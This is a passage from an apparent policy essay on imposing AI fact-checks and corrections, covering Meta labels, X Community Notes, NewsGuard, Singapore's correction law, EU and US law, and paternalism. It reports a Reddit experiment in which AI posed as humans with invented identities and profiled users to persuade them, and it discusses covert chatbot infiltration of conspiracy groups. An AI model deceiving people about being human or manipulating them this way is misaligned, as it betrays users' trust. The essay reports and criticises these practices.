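People can also leave an optional tool when it performs badly, which protects them and shows the developer that something is wrong. A mandatory tool doesn't lose users this way, so its developer needs another way to detect errors, such as independent audits or an easy way to appeal. Google's AI summaries already have part of this problem, since NPR reports that users can't opt out of them, although they can use a different search engine. DuckDuckGo lets people turn its summaries off. Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions that NPR told Microsoft had produced wrong ones, but this kind of fix depends on someone reporting the errors.

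A mandatory tool is also more valuable to a propagandist, because people can't opt out of it. Someone who corrupts a small browser extension reaches a few thousand people, most of whom can uninstall it, while someone who controls a mandatory tool would reach the whole country. The safeguards can't fully prevent this, because whoever runs the tool also controls its instructions. Costello and colleagues made GPT-4o more truthful by changing its instructions, and a later owner or government could remove those changes without telling users.

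## Where have corrections already been imposed, and what does the law allow?

Companies have been showing corrections to people who did not ask for them since at least 2016, when Facebook began labeling posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Since 2019, Singapore has had a law that compels corrections. In the United States and the European Union, platforms may generally attach warnings to posts without readers' consent, but governments have much less power to make them do so, especially in the US. The corrections imposed so far cover individual posts or websites, not everything a person reads, and they provide more evidence about political reactions than about changes in belief.

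### Meta's fact-check labels

Meta chose to label posts on Facebook and Instagram and paid outside fact-checking organizations to decide which ones to label. According to PolitiFact, one of the first partners, Meta flagged suspicious posts and the fact-checkers chose which claims to check. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified anyone who had shared it or tried to. People whose posts were labeled could appeal or, as Poynter (2025) explains, correct the post and have the label removed.

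Readers could scroll past a label but couldn't turn the labels off. From 2023, however, Facebook let Americans choose whether it moved fact-checked posts lower in their feeds. This demotion was arguably a greater imposition than labelling, because readers can't disagree with a decision about a post they never see. Meta exempted politicians' own posts, so the programme left out some of the people with the largest audiences.

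Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused the fact-checkers of political bias. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, replied in OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares* (2025) that the fact-checkers had all signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan. Some of their organizations depended heavily on Meta's money, so its decision threatened the fact-checkers as well as removing the labels.

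The public may not have wanted the change. Glauser describes a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. Groups of ordinary people could earn as much trust only if they were large and politically balanced and had discussed the question. Contributors to community notes vote separately, without that discussion.

The new system penalizes people less for what they post. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, note that Meta had stopped its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers rated false, but did not do the same for posts with community notes. The change's effect on Americans' beliefs is unknown, because Meta ended the labels for all of them, leaving no comparison group.

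### Community Notes on X

X gives readers no more choice than Meta did. When raters who usually disagree approve a note, everyone sees it, and the person who wrote the post can only ask for another review. But X publishes the programme's data, so outsiders can measure its speed and coverage.

X still never displays most Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and its figures imply that X displayed about 9.6% of them. Among notes that reached a verdict, the median time was about six hours, and one in ten took nearly two days. By then, many of the people who will ever see a post have already seen it.

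AI writers have quickly taken over much of the note writing. They submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that X displayed in the first three weeks of May. A public dashboard, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows an AI share of almost 59% on 5 May. By June, X's own AI writer was producing about half of the displayed notes. Volunteers still vote on the notes, but X, which designed the voting rule, now also writes many of them.

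In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This doesn't prove that AI writes better notes, because humans and AI choose different posts. For example, humans write many notes about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly skip. On the smaller set of posts described earlier, where both had written notes, X displayed a larger share of the human notes.

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary, a reason cited in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. X's system lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't use a note to confirm that a post is accurate. Human raters catch many unnecessary notes before the public sees them.

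Even an unapproved note can spread a false claim. In October 2025, a draft note on X wrongly claimed that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, and only some users could see it, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that was later deleted.

The evidence on how people react to successful notes is mixed. RMIT's *The Repost #05* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation, summarizes studies in which, after a post received a note, people shared it less and its author was more likely to delete it. But a note could also bring the author more followers. If those followers come to support someone they think X has treated unfairly, the note may reduce the reach of one post but increase that of the author's later ones.

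### NewsGuard in Microsoft's browser

The false-news warnings in Microsoft's browser, Edge, were opt-in, though they are sometimes cited as an example of imposed warnings. Microsoft offered NewsGuard's site ratings as an optional extension in 2018 and built them into the mobile version of Edge in January 2019. MacRumors' *Microsoft Adds NewsGuard to Edge Browser for iOS to Warn Users* (2019) quotes Microsoft as saying that customers still had to take action to use the feature.

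Publishers had no such choice. People who turned the feature on and visited the *Daily Mail*'s website saw a warning that it "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy and accountability". The Week's *Daily Mail hits out over ‘fake news’ rating by Microsoft app* reported that the newspaper demanded action. NewsGuard had published the rating the previous August, but told Nieman Lab that it heard nothing from the newspaper until Edge brought publicity. NewsGuard improved the rating within weeks, after discussions with the *Mail*.

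The later American dispute was much more serious. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission and now its chairman, wrote to the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Carr (2024) called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" and asked for a list of every product that used its ratings or let customers use them. The second category would include an optional browser feature. He also suggested that companies using NewsGuard might lose their protection under Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The threat was serious, though the good-faith condition Carr cited applies to only one of the law's two main protections.

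The Washington Times (2025) reported in February that Microsoft still provided NewsGuard free on its browser. But after a letter from Senator Cruz, Microsoft disavowed support for NewsGuard's separate media-literacy programme for schools, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Investigation Leads Microsoft to Disavow Support*.

The legal fight has mainly concerned advertising. Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid dubious sites, which costs those sites money. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since its founding. In September the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that restrict their use of such ratings. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard calls the conditions a blacklist and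 the investigation retaliation for its journalism. It says its legal costs equal almost 30% of its revenue from the ratings service for advertisers.

The FTC rejected NewsGuard's petition against its demand for records, ruling that the demand was not retaliation. In April 2026 it announced action against what it called collusion between the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Three more agencies accepted similar conditions, which let them use judgements about a site's accuracy or journalistic standards only if an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a judge refused to suspend the merger conditions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG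 Merger Condition* (2026) covers the hearing in October.

NewsGuard's critics include left-leaning outlets too, one of which sued it and lost. Whether or not its ratings are biased, a government that disliked them could pressure the company and its customers without banning any warnings.

### Corrections by order in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets ministers decide what is false. If a minister considers that someone has spread a false statement of fact in Singapore, and that a correction is in the public interest, the minister can order that person to post one. The original statement can stay up. The minister can also order a platform to show the correction to every user in Singapore who sees the statement. Neither the author nor the reader can refuse the correction.

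Someone who disobeys an order can be fined up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, jailed for up to a year, or both. They can ask the minister to cancel the order and then appeal to the High Court, but they must normally comply in the meantime. Singapore's highest court upheld the law in 2021.

In an early case from November 2019, Alex Tan, a blogger living in Australia, ignored an order to correct a Facebook post that made accusations about Singapore's elections. The government then ordered Facebook to add a notice. It said that the law required Facebook to tell users in Singapore that the government considered the post false. After further refusals, the government ordered Facebook to block Tan's page in Singapore in February 2020, and Tan opened new pages.

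Singapore's government defends the law as a way to answer falsehoods without removing them. That is an advantage over deletion, but Tan's case shows that a compulsory correction can depend on the threat of something harsher. The early orders also went largely to opposition politicians and critics of the government. When a minister corrects an accusation against the government, readers learn that the government disagrees, but they get little evidence about who is right. The law does not require anyone to measure whether the corrections change readers' beliefs.

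### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people who did not know they were talking to a machine. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to change it. They can award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion.

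The researchers tried three versions of the AI. One version saw only the person's post, and another was trained on comments that had earned deltas. A third received guesses about the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from their earlier comments. Some accounts also used invented identities, such as a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

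The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Many members were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. The researchers replied that the subject was important and that they had read every comment before posting it, but they agreed not to publish the results.

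In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The experiment tested persuasion, not fact-checking. The AI argued against whatever the person believed, true or not, and an invented life story could earn a delta as easily as good evidence. The people it argued with had also asked for counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than someone who wants to be left alone. The result is therefore poor evidence that unrequested debunking would work.

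The reaction is more relevant, because even people who had invited strangers to argue with them objected when the stranger was secretly an AI. It isn't clear how much of the anger was about the secrecy and how much was about the profiling or fake identities. Openly labelled bots received a friendlier response in the climate forums described earlier.

### What a platform may choose

American law gives platforms wide freedom to add warnings. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting what large platforms could do to users' posts, and Florida's definition of censorship included adding a note to a post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court did not finally strike down either law. It sent the challenges back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform exercises its own freedom of speech when it selects,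 arranges and labels posts in a feed. In a passage that NewsGuard quotes in its complaint, the Court rejected the idea that government may decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

So Americans have no constitutional right to a feed without warnings. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains governments and not companies.

AI could complicate this. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing its own views. A platform also takes a greater legal risk if it writes the warnings itself. Section 230 protects platforms when users post something defamatory, but courts have not settled whether it also covers text from a platform's own AI. If an AI note falsely called a man a murderer, he might be able to sue the platform.

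In the European Union, platforms can also choose to add warnings, but the Digital Services Act requires them to explain their moderation rules in their terms and give reasons when they remove or demote someone's post. All but the smallest platforms must offer a way to complain.

The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI tools. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An accurate note or an openly labelled debunking chatbot would almost certainly be legal, but a chatbot that invented evidence to talk patients out of cancer treatment could well be banned.

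Since August 2026, AI systems that deal directly with people must also disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A company in the EU therefore can't lawfully make its chatbot more persuasive by presenting it as human, as Ballot and colleagues did in their experiment. Another rule requires disclosure when AI writes text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is unclear whether votes by anonymous volunteers would count as such a review.

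### What a state may require

A government in the United States can publish its own corrections, but it can rarely force anyone else to display them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. A law that required X to put official corrections under political posts would face a similar objection.

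Commercial advertising is an exception. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have been able to require advertisers to include some purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A government might therefore be able to require a warning on an advertisement for a fake cure. Requiring one on the flu post would be much harder to justify, because its author isn't selling anything and people would argue about whether its inference is faulty.

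In 2024, California passed a law requiring large platforms to remove some deceptive AI-made election content and label the rest. A federal judge ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 prevented the state from enforcing it. Congress could amend Section 230 to allow such a law, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which Congress cannot change through ordinary legislation.

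Officials can't avoid these limits by threatening companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the FTC did this to NewsGuard. The same principle would apply to an administration that wanted more fact-checking and threatened platforms that refused to demote particular views. Officials may still try to persuade platforms, but persuasion is often hard to tell from a threat.

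The European Union can require more, but indirectly. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights such as free expression. The law mentions giving users more information as one possible measure, so a platform could use AI warnings to comply, but it doesn't have to. The law gives no official a general power to write the warnings.

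The European Commission can investigate whether a platform's measures are good enough and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The investigation of X that it opened in December 2023 covered, among other things, how well Community Notes dealt with manipulated information. A platform that removed its labels in Europe might therefore have to show that it was reducing the risks in another way, which may be one reason Meta started with the United States.

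The same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post or store. Its duties on serious risks don't apply to browsers as such. A European government that wanted a mandatory warning tool in every browser would therefore need a new law that satisfied the EU's protections for privacy and free expression.

### Why compulsion might not work

The people who most resent a warning can go somewhere else. When Parler went offline in 2021, consumption of fringe content moved to similar sites, and Tan responded to Singapore's block by opening new pages. Even a few departures could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people hold a false belief, and a mandatory warning lowers the strength of that belief by 2 points in each of the 90 who stay. The other 10 move to a site where nobody contradicts them, and their belief rises by 20 points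 each. The total rise of 200 points exceeds the total fall of 180, so average belief ends up slightly higher.

Private messages are even harder to correct. If the man with the flu post had received it from his sister on WhatsApp, WhatsApp couldn't have added a note as X can, because encryption lets only the two of them read the message. Software on his phone could check the message after decryption. But a government that required this would be putting software that reads private messages on every phone, and someone could later change it to look for other things.

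A tool that covers the whole web has a similar problem. X already stores the posts it labels, so adding a note reveals little new about its users, but a browser tool has to find out what each person is reading. If ten million people each open 100 pages a day and the tool sends every address to a central server, the server receives a billion records a day. Over a few months, these records could show who was reading about abortion, bankruptcy or leaving a religion. Even if nobody misused the records, people who knew about them might avoid some subjects.

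Technical design can reduce this risk. Many browsers already warn users about sites that steal passwords, and they can check an address against a list while sending only a scrambled fragment of the address. A tool could look up ready-made notes on popular pages in much the same way. For a page that nobody has checked, the tool would have to send the text away or run an AI model on the user's device. Small models can run there, but they would probably make more mistakes.

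European privacy law would also make it difficult to impose warnings. Records of what people read can reveal their health, religion or political opinions, and the EU's data protection law generally forbids companies from processing such information without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Separate rules usually require consent before software takes information from a person's device, unless the person has asked for a service that needs it. An opt-in tool can get consent when the user turns it on, but an imposed tool, which runs without consent, would have to avoid collecting the information or rely on a special law.

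Finally, the next government or owner may want the opposite. Meta dropped its American fact-checkers soon after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and RMIT reports that Google also decided to stop highlighting fact-checks in search results. In its complaint, NewsGuard quotes Andrew Ferguson, who wrote in November 2024 that "no government agency should be in the business of policing speech". Less than a year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC was restricting how advertising agencies could use judgements about the accuracy of news. A law that made everyone see AI warnings would give officials like him, or their opponents, a say in what the warnings contained.

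## Is it right to give people corrections they did not choose?

Giving people corrections they did not choose can be right if the corrections are open about their source, give reasons and leave people free to ignore them. A two-line note under the flu post can meet these conditions. A government agent arguing under a false name does not meet them, and neither does a tool that secretly selects people for their beliefs. Most of the arguments on this question come from older debates about paternalism, nudges and propaganda, and they apply to AI with a few changes.

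### Preventing harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use compulsion to stop people from harming others, but never merely for their own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that Mill presented this as one principle when it is two. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the second, which rules out paternalism, is controversial.

If the man with the flu post skips his flu vaccine, most of the extra risk is his own, but a parent who refuses a measles vaccine for a child also endangers babies who are too young for it and people who can't have it for medical reasons. The philosopher Neil Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) lists the loss of this shared protection among the social problems that resistance to evidence causes.

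Violence is a clearer case of harm to others. Harris (2024), in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology*, describes the man who took a gun to the Pizzagate restaurant. In a message recorded on the way, he told his children that people have a duty to protect those who can't protect themselves. He seems to have been sincere, so a correction might have stopped him if it had reached him in time and he had believed it. Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, argue that a theory can be dangerous even if few believers act on it. Many people shared the Oklahoma City bombers' beliefs about the federal government but never acted on them.

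Imposing corrections also means interfering with many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has a million believers, ten of whom would commit violence, and that a correction persuades a fifth of believers that the theory is probably false. If the ten are typical, the correction would stop two of them. It would probably stop fewer, since the people most ready to act may be the most certain. Preventing even one attack would easily justify showing a million people a short note, but not reading their private messages. The benefit is still hypothetical, because the experiments on warnings and dialogues have not shown that either prevents violence or increases vaccination.

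Mill's second principle restricts compulsion, and a note involves very little compulsion. He wrote that a person's own good justifies reasoning with him or persuading him, but not forcing him. By that standard, it is acceptable to offer someone a correction for his own sake. A note he can't switch off is closer to compulsion, though he can still ignore it.

### Correcting people for their own good

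Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991. He began with the rule that if you control the evidence on a question someone else has to decide, you should give them all the relevant evidence you can easily provide. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) discusses his best-known exception, in which judges keep hearsay and details of a defendant's past crimes from jurors, without asking them, because this may make a correct verdict more likely.

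An AI note interferes less than the judge does, because it adds evidence without hiding any. Meta's demotion of posts was closer to Goldman's example. But courts have safeguards that a warning tool may lack, such as published rules of evidence, lawyers who can object and a higher court that can overturn the result.

Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), argues that we can't rely on ourselves to improve our own beliefs, so we should accept some interference that we haven't consented to. People tend to underestimate their own biases, so those who need help often won't look for it. The evidence on voluntary use gives this some support. For example, DeVerna and colleagues' participants did not single out false headlines to check.

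However, Ahlstrom-Vij defends interference only if there is evidence that everyone it affects is highly likely to end up better off in what they believe. The imaginary warning tool described earlier would fail this test, because most of its warnings to an ordinary reader would be wrong. A tool that improved the beliefs of heavy consumers of false news but worsened those of ordinary readers would also fail, even if beliefs became more accurate on average.

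*Science communication paternalism and spillovers* sets a similar standard. Anyone who interferes must know unusually well what is true and how others will respond, which most would-be paternalists don't. An AI tool may meet this standard on whether the moon landings happened, but it won't on who fired shots an hour ago. The case for paternalism therefore has to be made for particular kinds of claim, and it can't justify a tool that interrupts people about everything.

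Even justified interference may be hard to carry out. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (2022) examines how anyone could use such interference widely against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. One obvious difficulty is that many of the people it is meant to help distrust the institutions that would run it.

### Is there a neutral default?

The selection of posts readers see on X isn't neutral, because an algorithm chooses what to put first and readers don't agree to each choice. Harris argues that platforms have to control what spreads whether or not they try to fight misinformation, so they can't avoid some of the ill effects that critics blame on content moderation. Levy makes the related point that every claim comes from some source and people react to the source, so whoever publishes a correction influences how readers take it.

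This is a good reply to a platform that claims to leave people's beliefs alone. It doesn't show that any particular intervention is acceptable. A supermarket has to put something at eye level, but that doesn't entitle its staff to follow customers round the shop and argue with them about what they buy.

The argument is also weaker for browsers than for feeds. X chooses which posts to show, while a browser can show the page its user asked for and add nothing. Someone still has to decide whether a built-in tool starts on or off, but if neither setting is neutral, the obvious remedy is to make the setting easy to change. So the argument gives some support to tools that are on by default but hardly any to mandatory ones.

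### Nudges that give reasons

A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, influences people's choices by changing how the options appear, without removing any of them. Critics object that nudges bypass people's reasoning, since being at eye level is no reason to eat something. Levy agrees that bypassing a person's reasoning is disrespectful, but he argues that some nudges, which he calls "nudges to reason", instead change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence.

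Levy's main example is the choice of messenger. In research by Nyhan and Reifler, a correction of a myth about Barack Obama's policies worked on conservatives when it came from a conservative think tank and a conservative news channel, but backfired when both were liberal. When people admit something that hurts their own side, that is a sign that the evidence for it is good. Levy therefore concludes that people who give such admissions extra weight are reasoning well, even though choosing the messenger may look like a trick because the evidence is equally strong whoever reports it.

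Later research has found that backfire effects are very rare. This doesn't weaken Levy's argument much, because in *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to his critic Geoff Keeling, he treats the effect only as an example of how people resist evidence.

The example of the messenger is harder to apply to AI, because an AI has no side of its own to speak against. If a developer gave a chatbot a conservative persona so that conservatives would believe its corrections, the persona would imitate a trustworthy signal without the real allegiance that makes the signal informative. A developer who exaggerated a tool's accuracy would be doing something similar. Levy doesn't defend either practice, since he thinks deceiving people is disrespectful whatever mental process it exploits.

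His argument works best for notes that include reasons. A note that compares the flu death rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people gives the man a reason he can check. A bare "false" gives him a good reason only if the tool is reliable, and he may have no way of knowing whether it is.

Keeling's objection included the example of a government that makes newspapers publish articles from a different political perspective. Levy replies that an open policy of this kind doesn't disrespect readers, who can still decide whether to read the articles. The newspapers might have a stronger objection. By Levy's reasoning, a note that people can scroll past doesn't disrespect them either. It is less clear that the same is true of a full-screen warning that people must read before they can continue.

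### Who decides what is false?

Some people want to judge for themselves, even when a correction is accurate and gives good reasons. Others want to see false posts so that they can warn friends and family, or to know what the people around them are sharing, according to earlier research that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite. A note respects these wishes better than removal does, because the post stays readable. But readers may still see someone else's verdict before they have formed their own, which is a drawback, though a small one if the note is short and usually right.

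A more serious objection concerns who judges the claims. The Cato Institute argues that evidence can often settle whether a claim is false, but whether it is misleading depends on which facts people think matter. It lists ten statements about COVID-19 that people have called misinformation or could call misinformation. One is that the virus started in a laboratory in Wuhan. Another comes from a person who had a bad reaction to the vaccine and wants to warn others. That person may be telling the truth, and a warning on the post would suggest they are lying. Cato would rather give users more control over what they see than have companies or governments correct them.

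This objection is weak against a note correcting the claim that vaccines contain microchips, but much stronger against Forethought's rhetoric highlighting. That tool would flag loaded language and selective quotation, and people often disagree about what counts as either. The flu post falls in between, because its statistic may be correct, but anyone can do the arithmetic that shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. The safest correction would supply the missing figures without judging the author. Whoever runs the tool could still be biased in choosing which posts to correct.

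### The proposal to infiltrate conspiracy groups

The best-known proposal for correcting people who haven't asked for it is older than these chatbots. Sunstein and Vermeule considered five things a government might do about conspiracy theories. It could ban them, tax the people who spread them, argue against them, hire credible outsiders to argue against them, or informally encourage outsiders to help. They recommended a mix of the last three, which they called "cognitive infiltration". Officials or their allies would join groups that spread the theories, online or in person, and raise doubts.

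They thought this was necessary because members of such groups hear mostly from one another. A belief that looks absurd from outside can be a reasonable response to what a member has heard. Members can treat a government rebuttal as part of the plot, so someone inside the group might have a better chance of persuading them.

The officials could say who they were, as State Department staff had done in radical Islamist chat rooms. They could also take part anonymously or even under false identities. Sunstein and Vermeule considered secrecy riskier but potentially more effective. They admitted that if the officials were exposed, the theory could become more entrenched and members could suspect anyone who voiced a genuine doubt. But they also saw a possible benefit, because this suspicion would make it harder for the group to organize.

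Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, attacks almost every step of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument. He notes that they admit some conspiracy theories are true, then write as if all were false and needed a cure. To illustrate the problem, he asks readers to imagine a paper called "Scientific Theories: Causes and Cures". He also objects that they assume the government is well motivated, which many conspiracy theories question. Hagen, in *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts*, similarly accuses them of caricaturing people who doubt official accounts.

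Coady's best point is that the secret version would confirm what it was meant to refute. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that open societies rarely keep government secrets for long. If so, members would probably discover the infiltration and would then correctly believe in one more conspiracy. Similarly, the FBI's secret COINTELPRO programme, which infiltrated and tried to discredit civil rights and anti-war groups, came to light because activists burgled an FBI office and stole the documents.

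Coady is a little unfair to Sunstein and Vermeule. He quotes them as recommending that officials "should participate anonymously", but in their 2009 article they wrote "would" and were describing one of two options. They also ruled out infiltration for surveillance. However, they called both options potentially useful, so his objection to the secret one still applies.

Chatbots would make secret infiltration much easier, because one operator could run thousands of invented members. The Zurich researchers did something similar on Reddit, on a small scale. The main excuse for secrecy is that believers would dismiss anyone who openly came to correct them. That was a reasonable assumption in 2009, but the experiments by Costello and colleagues weaken it, because debunking still worked when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

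Secrecy might still make persuasion more effective, as it seemed to with Ballot and colleagues' vaccine sceptics. The moderators of a conspiracy forum could also ban an openly labelled bot before anyone listened to it. So a defender of secrecy can argue that it would sometimes help, but not that persuasion depends on it. To justify secrecy, the extra effect would have to outweigh the wrong of deceiving people and the damage when they found out.

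### When corrections damage trust

Harris thinks misinformation threatens knowledge by making people believe falsehoods, making them distrust true reports, and making even genuine evidence less informative. Most efforts to fight it focus on the first threat, and Harris warns that heavy-handed efforts can worsen the other two.

He illustrates the effects of distrust with the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who went on fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island for about 30 years. Search parties left newspapers and family photographs, but Onoda decided they were fakes. When he heard his brother singing through a microphone, he took him for an impersonator. Onoda had been trained to expect deception, so he saw every piece of true evidence as a possible trick.

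Harris compares the third threat to counterfeit money. Once enough forged banknotes are in circulation, it is reasonable to doubt the real ones. The comparison also counts against secret persuasion in a good cause. If people learned that some of the friendly strangers defending vaccines online were government chatbots, they would have good reason to trust all such strangers less, including the real doctors.

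Harris gives arguments both against and for content moderation. The arguments against it are that moderators will miss things, that many people don't trust them, and that interfering with what people say makes apparent agreement weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how many people would have disagreed. The arguments for it are that moderation can reduce all three threats and that people have limitations that help misinformation spread. People are also bad at judging how much evidence other people's agreement provides, so interfering with that evidence does less damage than it seems. Harris concludes that moderation should strengthen people's own judgement, for example by helping them assess the track records of sources.

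The worry about agreement applies much more to removal and hidden demotion than to notes, because a note leaves the dissenting post visible. The worry about distrust applies to notes too, and one-session experiments can't show whether years of unwanted notes would make people more distrustful.

### Teaching people to check for themselves

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges, which can change what people do without changing their minds, with "boosts", which teach people a skill they can use on their own. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) applies both to online misinformation. A boost might teach someone to look up what other sites say about an unfamiliar source before reading further. For the flu post, it might teach the man that whenever he reads what share of the dead had the jab, he should ask what share of all older people had it.

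*Nudge strategies for behavior-based prevention and control of neglected tropical diseases*, a review of nudges in public health, describes boosts as better than nudges at fostering autonomy, because nudges use people's biases. But the two aren't sharply distinct. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* equates boosts of this kind with what Sunstein calls "educative nudges", and a note that explains its reasoning could also teach a reader something.

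Boosts avoid most of the objections to imposed correction, but they don't solve the problem of reach. A platform can show people a note whether or not they want it, but people have to cooperate to learn a skill such as statistics, and those who are confident in a false belief have little reason to.

Boosts do draw attention to the risk that people will come to depend on warnings, as they seemed to depend on conversations with an AI in the four-week study described earlier. A tool could then gradually weaken people's ability to judge, even if it respected their judgement by giving a reason each time. A developer could guard against this by sometimes showing a question before the answer, as FallacyCheck does, and by testing what users can do with the tool switched off.

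### Labels with and without an off switch

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any imposed tool. The table gives the answers for four tools, assuming their operators are honest.

| Tool | Disclosed? | Can people refuse it? | Gives reasons? | Leaves content readable? | Can people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label with an off switch | Yes | Yes | If it explains the verdict | Yes | If the operator sets up a process |
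| Label without one | Yes | No, only ignore it | If it explains the verdict | Yes | Same, but much more important |
| Unrequested chatbot | If it states its aim | Yes, if it stays closed | Yes | Yes | The user can argue back, but the author it contradicts may never know |
| Tool aimed at believers | The warning, but perhaps not the profile | Hard to refuse the profiling | Possibly | Yes | Hard, since people must first know about the profile |

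The label that readers can switch off is the easiest to defend. But people whose posts are labeled need a way to appeal, because they can't switch the label off for their readers, and a wrong label could damage their reputation.

Removing the off switch would extend warning labels to people who would have turned them off, but it might not add much benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label is on by default for 100 people who hold a false belief. Eighty leave it on, and it lowers their belief by 2 points each, or 160 in total. The 20 who would switch it off respond about half as much, as the most distrustful people did in Martel and Rand's experiments. Forcing the label on them would therefore lower their belief by 1 point each, or 20 in total, so a label with an off switch already provides 89% of the benefit (160 ÷ 180). If two of the 20 left for a site where nobody contradicts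 them, and their belief rose by 10 points each, the extra benefit would disappear.

This depends heavily on how many people would use the switch. If 60 of the 100 did, a mandatory label would provide 140 points of benefit instead of 80, which would make the case for compulsion much stronger. Platforms could find out by offering the switch and counting how many people use it.

An unremovable label is most defensible when a claim is demonstrably false and could get someone else hurt. If a post falsely said that a named restaurant was holding kidnapped children, the safety of the people who worked there should count for more than a reader's wish not to see the correction. If a state required such labels, accuracy would not be enough to justify them. The philosopher Schmidt, whose principles the public-health review endorses, accepts nudges that are suitably transparent and under democratic control.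 Labels would not meet that condition if a minister alone decided which accusations received them.

### A chatbot that opens the argument

A chatbot that starts a conversation takes more of a person's attention than a label does, and it may collect a record of their beliefs. But people accept some unrequested conversations. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an AI that started conversations about the content of a person's feed. Participants rated the AI's initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability, and felt no less in control than with a chatbot they had to start themselves.

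The designers had worked hard to avoid annoying people. The AI waited until someone had scrolled through about 20 items, then commented on the feed, noting for example that 70% of it was about food. It offered choices without telling the person what to do, and the person could close it with one tap. At an earlier stage, two participants had compared a more eager version to "someone looking over my shoulder".

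But being told that your feed is mostly food is less insulting than being told that you are wrong about vaccines. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that unrequested help can threaten people's view of themselves and put them off using the AI. A debunking chatbot would be more likely to do this, since its purpose is to tell people that they are mistaken.

For the flu post, the AI could say that it is an AI that checks claims and offer to show the death rates for people with and without the jab. If the man closed the message, it should stay closed. If it came back every time he opened the app, he could hardly refuse it, and the conversation would start to look like harassment.

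### A tool aimed only at believers

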